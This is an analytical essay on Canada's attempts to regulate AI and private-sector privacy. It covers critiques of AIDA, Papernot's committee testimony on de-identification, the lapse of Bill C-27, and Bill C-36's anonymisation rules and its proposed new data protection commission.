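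In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Teresa Scassa (2023) thought the government had misunderstood what "agile" regulation means. She traced the term to software development, where it describes teams that respond quickly to change. In her view, making regulations easier to change than a statute is not enough to make a law agile, because agility depends on regulators who can learn and adjust, often through guidance and codes of practice. AIDA created no independent regulator and, unlike the CPPA, made no provision for codes of practice. The government's timetable supports her view, since the regulations were expected to take two years to produce, although later changes to them might have been faster.

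Scassa also criticised the lack of public consultation before the bill appeared. PIPEDA's main principles, by contrast, came from a code that different stakeholder groups helped develop. She recommended scrapping AIDA and holding a proper consultation on how to regulate AI. Brandusescu and Sieber report that the government later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, only nine of them with civil society.

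Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau were more concerned with the power that AIDA gave the government. They argued in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* that the act's undefined terms only hinted at obligations, and that leaving regulations to fill the gaps meant little legal certainty and limited democratic oversight. The 2023 amendments improved certainty for businesses like the Toronto firm but did less for democratic oversight, because the cabinet could still rewrite the list of high-impact uses without a vote in Parliament. The government had promised to publish draft regulations for 60 days of public comment, but the cabinet would have made the final decision.

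Christelle Tessono and her colleagues had published a broader critique a year before the amendments, in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens et al., 2022). They wanted an independent body to enforce AIDA, and suggested a stronger Privacy Commissioner, a new AI tribunal, or an extension of the privacy tribunal that Bill C-27 already proposed. They particularly criticized letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, citing a two-year study in which environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited. The amendments partly met this objection by letting the Commissioner carry out audits, but the Commissioner could still tell a firm to audit itself or hire an auditor.

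Tessono and colleagues also opposed the exemptions for government and noted that the Department of National Defence had used two AI-driven hiring services. The Toronto firm's software might have fallen under AIDA when a bank used it to choose employees, but not when the department did. The government replied in 2023 that AIDA would still cover commercial systems sold to public bodies such as police forces and courts, but it left the exemption for National Defence in place.

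Tessono's other main objection was that AIDA dealt too narrowly with human rights. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported her concern about collective harms, where it may be hard to show how an AI system has hurt any particular person. For example, the output of hiring software that marked down applicants from poor neighbourhoods would have counted as biased under AIDA only if the neighbourhood stood in for race or another prohibited ground. The amendments required the cabinet to consider effects on society when it changed the list of high-impact uses, but left the definition of harm as it was. Tessono and her co-authors also wanted people to have the right to object to automated processing and to appeal the resulting decisions, neither of which AIDA provided.

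These concerns remained after the amendments. In December 2023, the Dais, a Toronto policy institute, published its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* after a roundtable with more than 30 participants. The submission still listed the harms the Act would cover and its model of oversight among its areas of concern.

### Lisa Austin and AIDA

Lisa Austin's known articles, interviews and talks appear to contain no detailed position on AIDA's definition of high-impact systems, its reliance on regulations or the independence of its Commissioner. Nicolas Papernot, who has written with her about the CPPA, commented on AIDA before the industry committee, but he spoke for himself.

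The University of Toronto Faculty of Law lists two of her papers whose titles might suggest a connection: "From Privacy to Social Legibility", which appeared in *Surveillance & Society* in 2022, and "Digital Power and Law's Rule", forthcoming in *Law and Philosophy*. The second title might bear on how much power a statute should give a minister, but we cannot infer from it whether she thought AIDA gave the minister too much, or whether she would have accepted flexible rules for a new technology.

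The original section 6 of AIDA, on anonymised data, was the part closest to Austin's published work. In 2021 she and her co-authors wanted privacy law to cover anonymous information, and section 6 would have regulated some uses of it that the CPPA did not. The November 2023 amendments replaced that section with the rule about disclosing AI systems. Austin does not seem to have commented on either version.

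## Committee testimony, the bill's death and its successor

Nicolas Papernot brought the argument against de-identification to Parliament when he spoke to the industry committee at its 107th meeting, in early 2024. He began his opening statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, with the CPPA, and described his arguments on it as "the result of discussions with professors Lisa Austin, David Lie and Aleksandar Nikolov".

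### What Papernot told the committee

His testimony on the CPPA mostly followed the 2022 commentary. He described the Victorian transit case and warned that de-identification creates "a false sense of security". He added that the Act's requirements did not match the best technical practice, because differential privacy does not depend on modifying personal information.

Papernot put more weight than the commentary did on AI as a tool for re-identification. The Melbourne researchers had started with people they knew or could read about, and traced them one at a time. Papernot pointed out that AI can automate the search for patterns and cover a large share of the people in a dataset. If he is right, it is harder to argue that re-identification takes too much work to be a common threat.

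Papernot then gave his views on AIDA, which he did not attribute to anyone else. He thought the original text was ambiguous about what counted as an AI system and as a high-impact system, and that the November 2023 amendments were moving in the right direction. His main complaint was that AIDA did not adequately address how developers select and prepare their data. A careless choice can leave some groups out, and he and his colleagues had shown that the problem grows when developers train new models on the output of older ones. He compared the result to a photocopy of a photocopy.

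Small groups suffer most. Suppose one in a hundred pictures in a training set shows people from a small minority, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. If the model generates a hundred pictures, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them shows the minority. A new model trained only on those pictures would then have no examples of the group. Real training sets are far larger, but rare cases still disappear first.

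AIDA dealt with bias mainly in a system's output, and Papernot wanted it to cover this earlier stage too. He also asked for plain-language documents that teachers could use and warned that Canada's funding for AI research was falling behind other countries'.

Part of Papernot's testimony resembles the data-quality duties that Austin and her co-authors proposed for AI developers in 2021. But that proposal predates AIDA, and the point about training on AI output came from Papernot's own research. His testimony is therefore very weak evidence of Austin's views on AIDA, though it is good evidence of her views on the CPPA.

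It is unclear whether Austin testified on Bill C-27 or sent the committee a brief. In 2016 she appeared before a different committee for its study of the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #21 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). She argued there that an agency can comply with the Act and still violate the privacy rights in Canada's constitution. The Act grew out of the welfare state, where the government needs people's information to provide services they want. She thought it dangerous to assume that the same rules were enough when agencies shared information for policing and national security.

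### How Bill C-27 ended

In November 2022 the Speaker allowed members to vote on AIDA separately from the bill's two privacy parts at second reading, the stage at which the House approves a bill in principle. According to the ruling on openparliament.ca, the privacy parts were closely related, but AIDA had almost no connection to them beyond a single reference to the CPPA. After the votes on 24 April 2023, all three parts still went to the industry committee together for study.

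In June 2023 the Conservative MP Rick Perkins spoke for a motion to split the bill in three, even though it had passed second reading. He argued that it "really is three separate bills" (debate reproduced by openparliament.ca), but the bill was not split. The committee heard witnesses from the autumn of 2023 into 2024 and then began clause-by-clause review, in which members debate and vote on amendments.

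Some of that debate concerned the problem Austin and her co-authors had raised. According to proceedings reproduced by openparliament.ca, Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party proposed an amendment to the definition of "anonymize" that he said came from the Privacy Commissioner. It left out the bill's reference to "generally accepted best practices", so an organisation could not have defended weak anonymisation by showing that it was common. It kept the rule that a person must be impossible to identify by any means.

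Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked Mark Schaan, a senior industry department official, whether any single technique could guarantee this without risk. Schaan began his answer by saying that it depended on the case, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Khaled El Emam and Adam Kardash had told the committee in 2023 that no technique could. Members were therefore considering whether to tighten a standard that some experts already thought nobody could meet. But the much looser definition of "de-identify" would have applied to most of the data in dispute.

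The committee had not finished studying Bill C-27 when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, on the prime minister's advice. Prorogation ended the session and every government bill that had not yet passed. The House can revive such a bill in a new session, but the government called an election before the House sat again.

Prorogation was the procedural cause of the bill's death and would have ended it regardless of its popularity, but it does not explain why C-27 was still in committee more than twenty months after second reading. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) attributes much of the delay to AIDA and the decision to combine it with privacy reform. This is plausible because witnesses and members had to divide their time between two subjects, and the government did not provide the full text of its AIDA amendments until seventeen months after it introduced the bill.

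But AIDA cannot be the whole explanation. The bill took ten months to pass second reading, before the committee had heard any witnesses. The privacy half had its own disputes, over the tribunal and the definitions. AIDA came last in the bill, so a committee working through the clauses in order had to settle the privacy provisions first. Bill C-11 contained no AI statute, and it too died in committee or before reaching it, when an election intervened nine months after its introduction. Splitting C-27 would probably have given the CPPA a better chance, but there is little reason to think it would have passed quickly.

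### De-identified data in Bill C-36

The government tried again on 15 June 2026, when its AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced Bill C-36. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy provisions with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Austin does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill, but much of the 2022 commentary applies directly to it.

The definition of "de-identify" has the same weakness as the CPPA's because it considers only direct identification. The law firm Gowling WLG summarises it as modifying personal information so that nobody can directly identify an individual from it, without necessarily eliminating the risk of identification. A transit agency that deleted passengers' names but left their trips intact could call the result de-identified.

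Protection also still depends on altering the data. Section 22, for example, would let companies share personal information without consent while they negotiate a merger or sale. They would have to de-identify the information first, unless doing so would defeat the purpose of the deal and they had considered the risk of harm. A seller could meet the de-identification requirement by removing customers' names from a file. Keeping the file and giving the buyer only differentially private totals would protect customers better, but the seller might have to argue about whether it had "modified" their information.

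Section 22 does add a safeguard, probably a welcome one from the commentary's point of view. The buyer must agree to use the information only for the transaction, protect it, and return or dispose of it if the deal fails. Teresa Scassa had suggested similar contracts for recipients of de-identified data under C-11. Such contracts cannot prevent theft, but they make the buyer responsible for how its staff use the information.

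Another exception could reduce the mismatch with differential privacy. An organisation could use or disclose information without consent for a legitimate interest that outweighs any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the individual. A reasonable person would have to expect the use, the organisation could not aim to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions, and it would have to assess the privacy impact beforehand. Gowling WLG lists no requirement to de-identify the data. A company that ran a differentially private analysis on records that had not been de-identified might therefore qualify, and the analysis's low risk to individuals would help it pass the balancing test. C-27 had a similar exception, but only for collection and use.

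An organisation that knowingly broke the bill's ban on re-identification could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. Gowling WLG's summary leaves open whom the ban would bind and whether administrative penalties would apply to careless violations. If the bill follows C-27 on both points, it keeps the gaps for private individuals and negligent companies that Austin and her colleagues criticised.

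The definition of "anonymize" has changed more. C-27 required that nobody could identify a person by any means, whereas C-36 requires "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances", which is close to the wording that El Emam and Kardash's network had requested. Suppose a clinic permanently reduces its records to each patient's diagnosis and ten-year age band. A relative who knows a patient unusually well might still recognise that patient's record. The clinic would fail C-27's test because of that possibility, but it might pass C-36's if it could show that such recognition was not reasonably foreseeable.

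The new test is more realistic, but it could remove more data from the law's protection. C-27 did not apply to anonymised information, and if C-36 treats it the same way, the clinic would have few duties once its records passed the test. Austin and her co-authors would have kept such information under the law, partly because of what someone might learn by combining databases, a risk that an organisation can easily miss if it judges only its own dataset.

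### What replaced the AI statute

C-36 contains no successor to AIDA. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* describes AI regulation as "effectively unbundled" from privacy. The change follows the government's national AI strategy of June 2026, which, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), favoured targeted legislation over a general AI act. Another bill, C-34, deals with social media and includes rules for AI chatbots.

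The privacy bill does regulate some uses of AI through its rules on automated decisions. If software recommended refusing someone a loan, the applicant could ask what kinds of personal information it had used, where that information came from and which factors mattered most. The applicant could also make a written case to an employee who could review the decision. This partly provides the right to challenge automated decisions that Christelle Tessono and her colleagues demanded. However, the right applies only to decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", which Gowling WLG considers a higher threshold than the "significant impact" in earlier reform legislation.

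These rights would do less than AIDA to prevent harm. AIDA would have required the company behind a high-impact lending system to look for bias and reduce it, whether or not a customer complained. Under C-36, an applicant has to suspect a problem and ask. An explanation of one refusal may not reveal that the system treats a whole group worse, because seeing that usually requires comparing many decisions.

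### The dispute over the new regulator

C-36 also drops the tribunal proposed in C-27. It would move responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would enforce the Act. Cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members, one of whom would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

If a customer complained about a retailer, this new commissioner would investigate and could issue a notice proposing an order and a penalty. Either side could ask the Commission to review the decision. The Commission could make binding orders and impose penalties, and the retailer could appeal to the Federal Court. Under C-27, the Privacy Commissioner would have recommended a penalty and a separate tribunal would have decided whether to impose it. Under C-36, the investigator's own organisation would review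 the case, so the value of the review depends partly on how willing the other members are to overrule a colleague.

The Government of Canada (2026) calls the Commission "arm's-length" and expects it to provide effective enforcement. The present system does need stronger enforcement, since, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* points out, the Privacy Commissioner cannot issue binding orders under PIPEDA. But that need doesn't justify replacing the Commissioner, because C-27 would have given the existing office the power to make orders. The better argument for a new body is that one regulator could handle privacy and online safety together, since many problems on social media involve both.

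Critics think this gives up too much independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament, and losing that independent officer is one of the concerns in *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a post on the Canadian Privacy Law Blog. The digital rights group OpenMedia is campaigning against the change, and its *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) objects that the Commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting investment in AI. Critics of AIDA had made nearly the same complaint about the industry minister.

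The comparison with AIDA is only partly fair, because AIDA's Commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department with no guaranteed term. A separate five-member commission should be harder for a minister to direct, though it would still have weaker ties to Parliament than the Privacy Commissioner has now. The bill would also require the regulator to consider economic growth, competition and innovation, alongside the sensitivity of the information and the interests of children. Gowling WLG sees this as a sign of proportionate enforcement, but it could equally give companies an argument for lower penalties.

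Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called moving responsibility for privacy to the new commission C-36's "biggest mistake". He supports the bill's new rights and penalties, but expects the commission to be overloaded and to take years to establish. C-36 also depends on another bill for its regulator. According to the Department of Justice Canada, Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, which C-36 would then rename and expand.

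C-34 was still before a Commons committee on 1 December 2026, when Geist testified about it. In his opening remarks, published in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by a commission that does not yet exist. Critics had made the same objection to AIDA.

C-36 had not become law by early December 2026. In late August, the Parliament of Canada listed it at second reading in the House of Commons, with no debate yet (*An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). On 23 November, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada still described PIPEDA as the country's federal private-sector privacy law (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information*, 2026). Even if Parliament passes C-36, PIPEDA may apply for several more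 years. In a post on the steps needed to bring the new Act into force, Geist (2026) estimated that Canadians would probably see no substantive reform until 2030 or later.
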